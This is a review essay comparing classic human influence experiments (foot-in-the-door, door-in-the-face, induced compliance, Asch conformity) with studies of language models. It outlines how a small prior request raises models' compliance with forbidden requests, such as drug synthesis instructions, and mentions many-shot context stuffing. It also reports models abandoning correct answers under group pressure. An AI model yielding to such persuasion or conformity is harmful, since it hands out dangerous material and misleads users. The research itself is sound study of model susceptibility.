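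Because the effects persisted, Meincke and colleagues conclude that susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning. Their design cannot establish this, because they switched reasoning on for every model. They would need to test the same models with reasoning off to learn whether it reduces the effects, leaves them unchanged or, as comparisons discussed later suggest is possible, changes their form.

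### Commitment and the foot in the door

Commitment produced the largest effect in both studies and has the closest match in human research. The technique, which psychologists call foot-in-the-door, is to make a small request before the one that matters. Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance Without Pressure*, telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they asked the women to let a team of men into their homes for two hours to list every household product. Of the women who had answered the earlier questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who heard only the larger request.

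That is a rise of 31 points and an odds ratio of 3.9, compared with 36 points and 5.5 for the three models in 2026. The effects look similar, but Freedman and Fraser had only 36 women in each group, and the 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio runs from about 1.4 to 11. The first experiment was also unusually successful. Meta-analyses by Beaman and colleagues (1983) and Dillard and colleagues (1984) found only a small average effect across the experiments that followed, and the models' response to commitment is larger than that average.

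The women and the model would refuse for different reasons. The women had to give up an afternoon and let strangers into their homes, but no rule forbade them to agree. A model gives up nothing by answering, and refuses because of its training. The women's earlier cooperation also still affected them three days later, whereas the model's earlier answer was in its context, word for word, when it received the second request.

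*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) lists three mechanisms that Freedman and Fraser proposed. The women may have felt an obligation to the caller or to themselves, become more interested in the subject, or lost the convenient excuse that they never did this kind of thing. To narrow these down, Freedman and Fraser included two more groups. Of the women who agreed to the questions but never had to answer them, 33.3% granted the large request, compared with 27.8% of those who only heard the caller describe his organisation. Contact with the caller therefore explains little of the effect, and actually answering the questions seems to matter most.

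Meincke and colleagues had no such intermediate groups. In their control condition, the model received only the target request. In the treatment condition, that request came after an easier one of the same type and the model's full answer. Compliance could have risen because the model was staying consistent with its earlier answer, which would correspond to commitment. But the earlier exchange also gave the model an example of a similar question answered with a detailed procedure, and language models readily continue patterns in their context window. Other researchers have raised compliance with harmful requests by filling the window with hundreds of such examples.

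The reciprocity prompts offer some help here, though the researchers did not design them for this purpose. They too placed instructions for a related compound in the context window, but the user supplied them. If related instructions were enough to draw out more instructions, compliance should have been high. It was 24% or 31%, depending on how the user had copied them, compared with 47% for the bare request and 83% after the model had given such instructions itself. Mere exposure to similar chemistry therefore looks like a poor explanation. Either the model's own authorship matters or the pattern of question and answer does. (The user's talk of favours may also have made the models suspicious, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

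The cleanest test would keep the earlier answer identical and vary only who appears to have written it. Critics of a related experiment on attitude change have attributed its result to "context window effects". Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject that explanation in *Reply to Cummins et al*, citing their own new data.

### Starting large instead of small

If models respond to social influence as people do, they should also respond to techniques outside Cialdini's seven principles. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tests one of these, door-in-the-face, which reverses the order of foot-in-the-door. The requester first asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for less. In the original 1975 experiment with people, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%, an odds ratio of 5. A later meta-analysis found an average odds ratio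 of only 1.46, but the effect is reliable, and a preregistered replication has confirmed it.

Jordan wrote 60 small requests, each asking a model for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which one deserves a particular criticism. Each also had a large version, which told the model to rank every institution of that type, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Nine models received the small requests under several conditions, ten times per condition. Two judge models from other companies scored each reply, which counted as compliance only if both agreed that the model had complied.

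The nine models included all three from the 2026 Wharton study. The table gives compliance with the small request for those three and for Claude Opus 5, which had the largest positive effect.

| Model | Asked directly | After answering a neutral question | After refusing the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
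| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |

Door-in-the-face did not reliably raise compliance in any of the three models on which Meincke and colleagues base their claim. It lowered compliance in Claude Haiku 4.5, and the changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to distinguish from chance. Among the other six models, it raised compliance in four Anthropic models and lowered it in GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The direction of the effect depended on the model's family, not its capability.

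This technique sometimes lowers compliance in people too. Jordan cites experiments in which agreement fell below the control level after an excessive or illegitimate first request, and a demand to insult everyone who disagrees might qualify. But the same opening requests more than doubled compliance in Claude Opus 5, so the requests themselves cannot explain why some models gained and others lost. In all nine models, compliance was higher after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing something unrelated. Scaling back a request therefore raises compliance somewhat in every model, but in several models having just refused lowers it by more.

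The neutral question is directly relevant to commitment. The model answered a factual question about the same type of institution, much as some of the women in Freedman and Fraser's study had only heard about the caller's organisation. The question lowered compliance in every model, including by 29 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 34 points in GPT-5 mini. Answering a question on the same topic is therefore not enough to make a model more agreeable. The earlier exchange in the Wharton study must have worked because it resembled the forbidden request. Either a drive for consistency or the continuation of a pattern could explain that.

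Jordan favours consistency as the explanation, meaning that a model's next answer follows from what its last one committed it to. If the model refuses only the extreme parts of a request, it can still grant the rest, but a broader refusal rules out the smaller request too. On this reading, consistency can make a model seem compliant after one exchange and resistant after another.

The type of request also limits the technique. Jordan repeated the test with requests from public safety benchmarks that six of the models had refused at least some of the time. Many asked for usable material such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant, and Claude Opus 5's compliance fell by 13 points. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests to explain the same topic, the models no longer refused 263 of them. The drug questions in the Wharton study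 asked for usable instructions, so on this evidence, retreating from a larger demand would probably not have increased compliance there, although the small first request raised it from 47% to 83%.

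## Attitude change after writing a one-sided essay

Meincke and colleagues found that a model is more likely to grant a request if it has just granted a smaller one. Psychologists have long argued that an act can change a person's opinions as well as their later behaviour. Someone who writes an essay as a favour, defending a policy they dislike, tends to dislike it a little less afterwards, even without new evidence. In 2025, researchers published a test of this effect on GPT-4o, and their result led to a dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* over whether the model has anything resembling a self.

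### Cognitive dissonance and induced compliance

The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 book *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, which people try to relieve. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji explains the theory in *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, a Harvard news article about the GPT-4o experiment, using Festinger's example of a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous. The smoker could quit, but is more likely to doubt the evidence or think of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes. Similarly, opposing a policy conflicts with having just written an essay in favor of it, and since the essay already exists, the opinion is easier to change.

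Researchers test this with a procedure called induced compliance, which gets participants to act against their own attitudes. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) describes how the procedure developed. Early experimenters paid people either a little or a lot. In theory, a large payment gives people an excuse for what they did, so they don't need to change their minds. Later experimenters varied choice instead. They might ask students to write an essay arguing for higher tuition fees, reminding one group that taking part was voluntary and instructing the other to do it. The instructed students can blame the experimenter for the essay, so the theory predicts that their attitudes will change less.

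Writing an essay could change someone's mind simply because thinking up arguments for higher fees makes those arguments seem more convincing. This should happen in both the high-choice and low-choice groups, since both write the same essay, so any extra change in the high-choice group needs another explanation.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory is an alternative to the dissonance explanation and involves no discomfort. It holds that people work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done. An essay written freely is better evidence of its author's views than one written to order, so this theory also predicts more attitude change under high choice.

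### GPT-4o's essays on Vladimir Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran, Banaji and colleagues (2025) ran two induced-compliance experiments on GPT-4o, with Vladimir Putin as the topic. Study 1 had 150 runs on the ordinary ChatGPT website in October 2024, with memory switched off. GPT-4o wrote a favourable essay about Putin in 50 runs, an unfavourable one in 50, and an essay about the normal distribution in the 50 control runs. The researchers told it that it could choose freely between a positive and a negative essay, but that they already had more of one kind and the other would be more useful to them. Experimenters use the same method with people, who nearly always "choose" the essay the experimenter wants.

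The researchers then announced an unrelated task, asking GPT-4o to rate Putin on four seven-point scales for his overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision. They told it to set the essay aside and give its "true perceptions", because a model might otherwise infer that someone who requests a favourable essay also wants a favourable rating. They combined each numerical rating with the model's verbal answer, since the two sometimes disagreed. For example, GPT-4o might call Putin a "slightly to somewhat bad" leader, which corresponds to 2.5 on the scale, but rate him 3.5.

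In pilot runs, GPT-4o's general opinion of Putin varied from day to day and between ChatGPT accounts. To keep this variation from skewing the comparison between conditions, the team collected the Study 1 runs in sets of three, one from each condition, on the same account and day.

GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the position its essay argued, despite the instruction to set the essay aside. They were higher than in the control runs after a favourable essay (d = 2.16) and lower after an unfavourable one (d = 1.80).

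Study 2 added a comparison between choice and no choice. It had 900 runs, 150 for each combination of essay and choice. In the no-choice conditions, the researchers demanded a particular essay. They had predicted that removing the choice would make no difference, since a machine presumably has no sense of its own freedom. The table gives the shifts in standard deviations of the ratings across all runs, with Cohen's d in brackets.

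| Comparison | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable essay against control | +0.95 (2.01) | +1.24 (2.75) |
| Unfavourable essay against control | −0.81 (1.37) | −1.09 (1.83) |
| Gap between the two essays | 1.76 (3.23) | 2.32 (4.18) |

Choice widened the gap between GPT-4o's ratings after the two essays by about a third, raising them by 0.29 after the favourable essay and lowering them by 0.27 after the unfavourable one. But the ratings also changed a lot when GPT-4o had no choice.

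Lehr and colleagues tested whether choice had an effect because GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice and then found its own arguments more persuasive. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin on quality and on how positive they were. Adjusting for these scores barely changed the effect. According to the Harvard article, the team also confirmed the result with essays about the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

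### How large the shifts are

Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous and conclude that they exceed anything in research on people. They cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Kenworthy and colleagues, which gives an average of d = 0.81 for induced compliance. A 2014 meta-analysis by Kim and colleagues gives 0.51. Most of the difference between 4.18 and either figure comes from how the numbers are calculated rather than from amplification.

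The 4.18 combines two shifts, since it measures the distance between runs that moved up and runs that moved down. In the human experiments, people normally argue only for the side they oppose, and the usual comparison is between high and low choice for the same essay, whereas the 4.18 compares different essays. Comparing choice with no choice for GPT-4o gives d = 0.98 for the favourable essay and 0.25 for the unfavourable one. These differ because choice also raised ratings slightly overall, which added to the shift after a favourable essay and partly cancelled the shift after an unfavourable one. The average of the two effects is about 0.6, which lies between the results of the two human meta-analyses.

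GPT-4o's ratings also varied little from run to run, which inflates d. The Harvard article gives the difference in ratings after the two essays in scale points for two of the four questions. When GPT-4o had a choice, it rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after a favourable essay than after an unfavourable one, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. If these gaps produce a d of about 4, the ratings within each condition must have had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points.

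People's answers on seven-point scales vary much more. In the populist-framing experiment, the human standard deviation was 1.37. Dividing GPT-4o's gap by that figure gives 1.1 to 1.5 standard deviations, or roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for each essay. This conversion is rough because opinions of Putin may vary more or less than opinions about the economy, the topic of that experiment. It still suggests a substantial shift in GPT-4o's ratings, but far less than four standard deviations. Lehr told Harvard that 600 words do not typically move people's view of a public figure this far, which is plausible, but the Putin experiments included no people for comparison.

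The effect of choice looks small under the same conversion. Choice moved GPT-4o's ratings by roughly a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, or about 0.15 human standard deviations.

### The replication in 39 laboratories

The meta-analyses of human studies are doubtful because many of the experiments behind them were very small. Groups of about 20 people were common, and some of the best-known results were implausibly large. Croyle and Cooper (1983) asked students who opposed a campus alcohol ban to write in favour of it, and reported an effect of d = 2.40 with ten people in each group.

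Vaidis and colleagues repeated a version of that experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They fixed the design and main analyses before collecting data. In most laboratories, students gave their opinion on raising tuition fees at least a week beforehand, so that the researchers could measure how far each person moved. The students then wrote one of three essays:

- an essay in favour of the increase, with a reminder that writing it was voluntary (1,891 students);
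- the same kind of essay, on instruction (1,725 students);
- an essay on a neutral topic, with the reminder (1,282 students).

Most earlier experiments compared only high-choice and low-choice groups, with no group that wrote a neutral essay. Students told to argue against their own view may still feel some dissonance, so this comparison measures the effect of choice but not the effect of writing the essay.

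The replication found no significant difference between students who wrote in favour of the increase by choice and those who wrote on instruction. With over 1,700 students in each group, the researchers would probably have detected an effect of choice as small as GPT-4o's. Writing an essay in favour did affect attitudes compared with writing a neutral one. A later commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, describes the replication as finding no evidence for the effect, which is true of the effect of choice but not of the effect of writing the essay.

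GPT-4o matched the theory better than people did. Its ratings shifted in the direction of the essay, as people's attitudes do, and shifted further when the prompt offered a choice, as the theory predicts for people. Its choice effect was similar to the human effect in the older meta-analyses, but the largest and most careful human experiment found an effect of about zero.

Lehr and colleagues describe attitude change without choice as untypical of people, and take its appearance in GPT-4o as a sign that something besides humanlike consistency may be involved. But in the replication, students who were told to write the essay changed their attitudes about as much as those who had a choice, so change without choice now looks quite human. Good evidence is lacking that people share GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice. The January 2025 preprint of *Kernels of Selfhood* states that choice strengthens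 these shifts in people, or is even necessary for them, and its main reference list does not include the replication.

It is still unclear whether having a choice affects how much people change their attitudes. A line of text reminding students that they can refuse may not be enough to make them feel responsible for an essay, especially when they have already come to the laboratory. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* looks for better evidence outside the laboratory, in studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. If choice does matter in those settings, the theory could be right and the essay experiment a poor test of it.

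The mismatch suggests that GPT-4o's behaviour might come from published accounts of dissonance theory, which Harvard describes as standard material in introductory psychology courses. The model's training text very likely contains many such accounts, and nearly all of them would say that choice matters. The prompt also used an instruction typical of dissonance experiments. The model could have reproduced the published pattern without any drive towards consistency, much as GPT-3 may have absorbed the published results on populist framing. Lehr and colleagues prefer the explanation that the tendency is embedded in ordinary language. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing for a disputed or invented psychological effect that has a large literature but no basis in how people behave, since a model that showed the effect would be following the literature.

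### The dispute over the context window

GPT-4o had its own essay in its context window when it rated Putin. Lehr and colleagues considered whether this alone explained their results, since several paragraphs of praise make further praise more likely. They accepted that it could account for Study 1 and for the shift in Study 2 when the model had no choice. But they argued that it could not account for the effect of choice, because the essays were just as positive or negative whether or not the model was given a choice.

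Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that this treats the context window as one hypothesis among several. Everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context window, including how it responds to being offered a choice. Calling something a context-window effect therefore doesn't explain it unless one also specifies which part of the text made the difference, and how.

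Cummins and colleagues also ran three experiments to test whether GPT-4o was adjusting its attitude to fit its own behaviour. If it was, its ratings should depend on whether it had written the essay itself. Each experiment repeated Study 1 with an additional condition in which the user supplied the essay in a message. The first used the ChatGPT website, the second used OpenAI's programming interface, and the third pasted the whole conversation into one block of text that labelled each part as the user's or the model's. In all three, GPT-4o's ratings moved in the direction of the essay, whoever had written it.

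GPT-4o's ratings also moved when a user had written the essay, which is strong evidence against reading Study 1 as dissonance, because people don't feel dissonance over an essay that someone else wrote. Authorship could still matter, though. People are persuaded by other people's essays too, and writing one themselves may have an additional effect. The same would be true of GPT-4o if its own essay moved its ratings further than a user's essay did. Cummins and colleagues report a shift in every condition, but their letter includes no test of whether the shifts were equally large.

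Their experiments also did not test the effect of choice, which is the basis for the claim about a self. They offer no data against that claim, but they argue that models often react strongly to trivial changes in a prompt's wording or format, and that nothing in the original study shows the reaction to choice is any different.

The prompts give some support to this argument. The no-choice prompt demanded an essay, while the choice prompt also mentioned that there were two kinds, that the researchers were short of one and that writing it would help them. GPT-4o could have responded to any of these details. Lehr and colleagues could separate them from choice with a prompt such as "We have plenty of negative essays and need positive ones, so you must write a positive one." If ratings after this prompt matched those in the choice condition, freedom to choose would not explain the difference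 between the original conditions. Finding the same result for three different presidents does not rule out an effect of these details, unless the researchers also varied the wording.

Lehr and colleagues reply that they did not treat the model as human, since their paper describes mimicry and denies that the results indicate sentience. They also report new data that they argue invalidate their critics' evidence. To support the original claim, the data would have to show that GPT-4o's ratings change more after it writes an essay than after a user gives it an identical one, or that offering the model a choice affects its ratings only when it writes the essay itself.

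### What an offer of choice tells a reader

Even if choice itself caused the effect, concluding that the model has a self would require a large further inference. Lehr and colleagues reason that an agent's choice can affect its attitudes only if there is an agent, at least as a point of reference in the model's processing. They call this a "functional analog" of a human self, meaning something that does a similar job without necessarily involving experience.

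A simpler explanation is that the model treats the conversation as evidence about what the essay's writer thinks. A stranger who read a transcript of someone praising Putin could reasonably guess that the writer would rate Putin highly, and more highly still if the writer could have written the opposite. Edward Jones and Victor Harris found this pattern in people in 1967. Participants who read essays for or against Fidel Castro assumed that the writers believed what they had written, most strongly when the writers had chosen their side, but to some extent even when it had been assigned.

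GPT-4o's ratings follow the same pattern. They differed greatly between the essays when it had no choice, and even more when it did. For a model that continues text, a favourable rating is the most plausible one after a voluntary defence of Putin. The model would not need an attitude of its own to protect, though it would need to keep track of who wrote the essay and under what conditions.

This explanation is close to Bem's theory that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as an observer would, so it doesn't make GPT-4o's response wholly unlike a human one. It also fits better than dissonance with the finding that essays for and against Putin moved GPT-4o's ratings by similar amounts, because an observer's inference predicts both shifts. People feel dissonance only after arguing against their own view, and GPT-4o cannot have started out both for and against Putin. Dissonance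 could therefore explain only one of the shifts, or perhaps part of each if the model's starting view was neutral.

Researchers could test this explanation by showing the transcript to a fresh copy of GPT-4o and asking it to predict the writer's ratings. If its predictions differed between the choice and no-choice conditions as much as the original ratings did, having written the essay would add nothing to the effect of choice.

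### Newer models

GPT-4o is now more than two years old, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the essay experiment on its successors. The closest evidence is about other ways earlier text affects a judgement. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* compared people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on a legal case in which only the order of the evidence changed. All three gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last, though the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o.

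*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a preprint on moral reasoning, includes trials that present material as coming from the model itself, a user or another AI. It reports that older models were affected more by what it calls memory than by instructions, while newer models mostly showed the opposite. GPT-4o largely failed to follow an instruction to set the essay aside, but if the preprint's finding also holds for essays, that instruction might work better on a newer model. For someone using a chatbot, starting a new conversation is more reliable because it removes the essay from the context window.

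## Pressure from a unanimous group

GPT-4o's ratings of Putin changed after an essay full of arguments, but a group can change people's answers without any argument, by agreeing on a different answer. Cialdini's principle of social proof relies on this, but the Wharton prompts only described in a sentence what others do. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested a much stronger form of this pressure, in which everyone else in a group gave the same plainly wrong answer.

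### Asch's line experiment

Asch showed participants a line and asked which of three other lines was the same length. Six to eight confederates, who posed as participants but followed Asch's instructions, answered aloud, nearly all of them before the real participant. On most trials they all named the same wrong line. The task was easy. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that 37 people who wrote down their answers without hearing a group made errors less than 0.7% of the time.

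When the group was wrong, Asch's 123 real participants gave a wrong answer 36.8% of the time on average, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023). Other accounts give about 32% and attribute the figure to Asch's 1951 report. Bond and Smith's 1996 meta-analysis of 44 close replications found an average of 25%. These averages combine people who responded very differently. About three quarters of Asch's participants conformed at least once and the rest never did, according to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article on how social psychologists present their findings.

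Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with students at the University of Bern, using five confederates and ten line tasks. The group answered six of the tasks incorrectly, and participants gave the same wrong answer an average of 33% of the time, ranging from 10% on one task to 47% on another. Participants in a second condition earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their average was 25%.

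The same students also answered five political questions after the confederates had all said yes or all said no. For example, 72% agreed that trade unions should have more power when the group said yes, and 29% when it said no. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader consider this remarkably close to the 33% result for lines, but that figure is a rise from almost no errors, whereas the 38 points are the gap between people pushed towards yes and people pushed towards no. No one answered the political questions alone, but if both groups pushed equally hard, each moved the answers by about 19 points.

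### Approval and information

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for following a group, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains. In informational conformity, people assume that the others are more likely to be right, as when someone follows the crowd to find the exit of an unfamiliar station. In normative conformity, they go along to gain acceptance or avoid the social consequences of disagreeing, as when someone laughs at a joke they did not understand because everyone else is laughing.

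Money can affect these motives in opposite ways. A reward for accuracy means people lose money if they answer wrongly to please the group, but it also gives them a reason to use whatever the group knows. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues that found both effects. A reward cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, and raised it when the task was difficult. The experiment had only 90 participants, and other studies of incentives have produced conflicting results.

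People also respond differently when the group isn't human. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reviews experiments in which computers, robots or avatars gave the answers. People often treated them as a source of information, especially on difficult tasks. In Asch's line-judging task, however, avatars and robots generally failed to produce normative conformity unless they had strong human features, such as a realistic appearance or gaze. A language model that reads a list of answers has no one watching it either. If models behaved like people in that position, they should rarely abandon an obvious answer.

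### Six agents and five protocols

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language. The model answered last, after six other agents, under one of five protocols:

- Raw: the model answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: the other agents all give the correct answer.
- Wrong Guidance: they all give the same wrong answer.
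- Trust: they answer correctly in earlier rounds, then all give the same wrong answer.
- Doubt: they answer wrongly in earlier rounds, then all give the correct answer.

For the last three protocols, the conformity rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly with the group. The table gives these rates for the largest model in each family.

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
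|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

Wrong Guidance is the closest to Asch's experiment, and its average of 23.5% is almost the same as Bond and Smith's 25%, but the match is partly a coincidence. Asch's questions were trivial, whereas Weng and colleagues chose difficult ones because difficulty encourages conformity. They also counted every new error, including answers that no one in the group had given. Smaller models would have produced a much higher average, since Qwen2's 7B version had a rate of 95.3%.

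In the Doubt protocol, the group ends up giving the correct answer, so a model makes an error by departing from it. The results show that a group's poor record can make a model abandon a correct answer that the group now shares, which should not count as conformity.

### Asch's lines as text

No published study seems to have given people and models the same conformity questions. The closest is *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), which drew each of Asch's lines as a row of equals signs so that models could read them as text. It added eight tasks on knowledge and reasoning and tested 12 freely downloadable models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model first answered the questions alone, and the experiment used only those it got right. The model then saw each of these questions again in a fresh context, below the answers of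 seven participants who had all chosen the same wrong option.

The models switched to the group's answer 13.3% of the time, compared with the 32% Asch reported for people. The effect looks weaker in the models, although most of their tasks, unlike Asch's, were not about lines. On the line task, five of the 12 models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, exceeded the human rate.

Those five results are weak evidence of group pressure, because small models were bad at the task. When alone, models with up to 4 billion parameters picked the correct line only 48% of the time, compared with 96% for models with at least 27 billion. A model guessing at random among three lines would choose the group's wrong line a third of the time, about as often as Asch's participants did. Excluding the questions a model got wrong alone still leaves those it got right by luck. The four largest models, which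 could do the line task, exceeded 20% in only two of 36 model-task combinations.

A model might also choose the group's answer simply because the same letter appears seven times in its context window. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the group's label also mattered in Soffer and colleagues' other conditions. When they told a model that it belonged to Group Blue, it followed a wrong majority from Group Blue 16.4% of the time and an otherwise identical majority from Group Green 4.2% of the time.

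People also conform more to their own group. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues in which conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when it belonged to another. The odds of conforming were about 16 times higher with an own-group majority for people and 4.5 times higher for the models, so the effect was weaker in the models.

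The models followed a wrong majority 17.4% of the time when it was made up of AIs and 11.8% of the time when it was made up of humans. This is hard to reconcile with Meincke and Shapiro's observation that a survey of people sways a model but a survey of AIs does not. The difference may come from the models or from the task, since agreeing on the answer to a science question differs from recommending an action.

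### One question, hundreds of answers

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They argue that judging lines is natural for people but not for models, so they asked the models to fill in a missing word instead. They asked each question many times to measure how a group changes a model's distribution of answers.

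One of their ten sentences is about Anna, who has studied for weeks but still has a certain feeling when she sees trigonometry problems in her exam. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the procedure went as follows:

1. GPT-6 Sol filled in the blank 100 times, each time in a new conversation. Its most frequent word was "dread".
2. Another model suggested words that GPT-6 Sol had never used, at three distances in meaning from "dread". These were "anxiety" (near), "unease" (medium) and "excitement" (far).
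3. GPT-6 Sol answered a multiple-choice question 100 times, with "dread", "anxiety" and two unsuitable filler words as the options. It never chose "anxiety".
4. It answered the same question another 100 times for each group size. The prompt now listed answers from one, two, five or ten invented participants, who had all chosen "anxiety".
5. The researchers compared the answers from steps 3 and 4.

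Their main measure is the conformity shift:

$$\Delta_n = s_n - s_0$$

Here $s_0$ is the share of runs in which the model chooses the group's word when it answers alone, and $s_n$ is the share when it sees $n$ other answers. For "anxiety", the shift was 22 points with one other answer, 66 with two, 96 with five and 68 with ten.

The shift covers only one of the four options, so Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also calculated the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all four shares. With five participants, "anxiety" gained 96 percentage points and "dread" lost about as many, so the distance was about 0.96. The two measures nearly always agreed, because the models chose a filler word in only 583 of almost 198,000 runs.

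How far the models shifted depended on which word the group chose. With ten participants, the average shift over all models and sentences was 49 points towards another word the model itself often used, 30 towards a near word, 24 towards a medium word and zero towards a far word. The shift towards a model's own frequent words ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate the model's own frequent words with informational influence, and the words it never used with something closer to normative influence. They state that these are only labels and do not claim that a model feels social pressure. The labels are still questionable. "Anxiety" fits the sentence about as well as "dread", so a model could reasonably take the other answers as evidence of which word is expected.

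The best counterpart to Asch's wrong line is a word with a distant meaning, such as "excitement", and no number of participants made GPT-6 Sol choose it over "dread". These models therefore don't show the effect Asch found in people when the group's answer is plainly wrong. The large shifts occur between two acceptable answers, and Asch's experiment gives little evidence of how people would respond in that case. Many people might also give up "dread" for "anxiety" if five others preferred it.

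### Group size, dissent, difficulty and money

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* reports that Asch's effect in people reached its full strength with a majority of three. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found a similar curve in language models, with average shifts that grew up to five participants and hardly changed between five and ten. They did not test three or four, so the models' curve could level off at the same point as the human one.

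A single dissenter has a much larger effect on people than on most models. When one confederate gave the correct answer, conformity in Asch's experiment fell from about 32% to 5.5%. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, the models' conformity barely changed, going from 13.3% to 14.1%. The four largest models conformed less, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, and five smaller ones conformed more. Models with up to 4 billion parameters still followed the wrong answer 25.2% of the time when two of the seven participants were correct, but only 3.5% of the time when four were.

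This pattern suggests that the smaller models respond to which answer has the most votes. One correct vote out of seven barely changes the count, but it matters a lot to a person who is embarrassed to disagree alone. The dissenter's strong effect on people is therefore a sign of normative conformity, and most of these models don't show it.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether dissent reduces conformity. Weng and colleagues found that Llama 3 made far fewer errors once the group was no longer unanimous, but one dissenter raised Qwen2's rate in the Trust protocol from about 30% to 40%. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (2026) tested models on pictures, which is closer to Asch's task, and describes their conformity as strikingly similar to people's. According to Soffer and colleagues, even a small share of correct answers reduced conformity in that study.

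Of the factors that affect human conformity, task difficulty most reliably affects models in the same way. People conform more when the lines they are comparing are closer in length, and Soffer and colleagues found that models generally conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for them. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models conform more when they are less certain of their own answer. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) cites earlier work with the same result and adds that models follow peers more when the peers seem confident. One would expect these results if models use the group's answers as information about which answer is correct.

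None of the experiments on models tested an equivalent of Franzen and Mader's payments, and a model has no use for money. Soffer and colleagues found that having models reason before answering cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. When Weng and colleagues asked models to double-check their answers, Llama 3's rate in the Trust protocol fell from 44.4% to 22.8%, but Qwen2's rose from 30.5% to 45.0%. Soffer and colleagues also cite evidence that reasoning makes models less willing to accept a group's answer when the group is right.

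### Reading about a group

The experiments on models follow Asch's design in using questions with a clear correct answer and having a majority give a wrong one first, but they lack its social setting. Asch's participants saw the lines for themselves and had to contradict other people aloud and in person, whereas a model only reads a list of what others supposedly answered and faces no consequences for disagreeing.

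Soffer and colleagues argue that using scripted participants matters little, because a live agent's answer would also reach the model as text. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of research on simulated societies, disagrees and reports that the most capable models immediately recognise this kind of prompt as a conformity experiment. When the researchers replaced the summary of others' answers with a round-table discussion between agents, the herd effect shrank and sometimes disappeared. They conclude that the earlier effect was probably an artefact of the method. But a discussion also makes it harder to see how many agents hold each view, so the group pressure may have been weaker.

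People can also recognise Asch's experiment, but the problem is easier to handle with them than with models. Franzen and Mader asked participants afterwards what the study was about and excluded three who had recognised the experiment or suspected the confederates. Researchers cannot easily find a model whose training text did not mention Asch's experiment, though they can disguise the experiment.

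*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tests for normative conformity in models directly. A model with a stated preference votes in an imaginary meeting of 20 participants, while the researchers vary the social circumstances. If its vote changes with those circumstances, information alone may not explain the change. But the model could still be predicting how a person would vote in such a meeting, which is also a problem in the framing experiment with GPT-3.

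*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) finds that models mainly treat the group's signals as information. When uncertainty was high, they weighted those signals at more than 1.55 and their private evidence at 0.81. The paper calls this overweighting of the group "normative-like", but it doesn't show that the models were seeking the group's approval.

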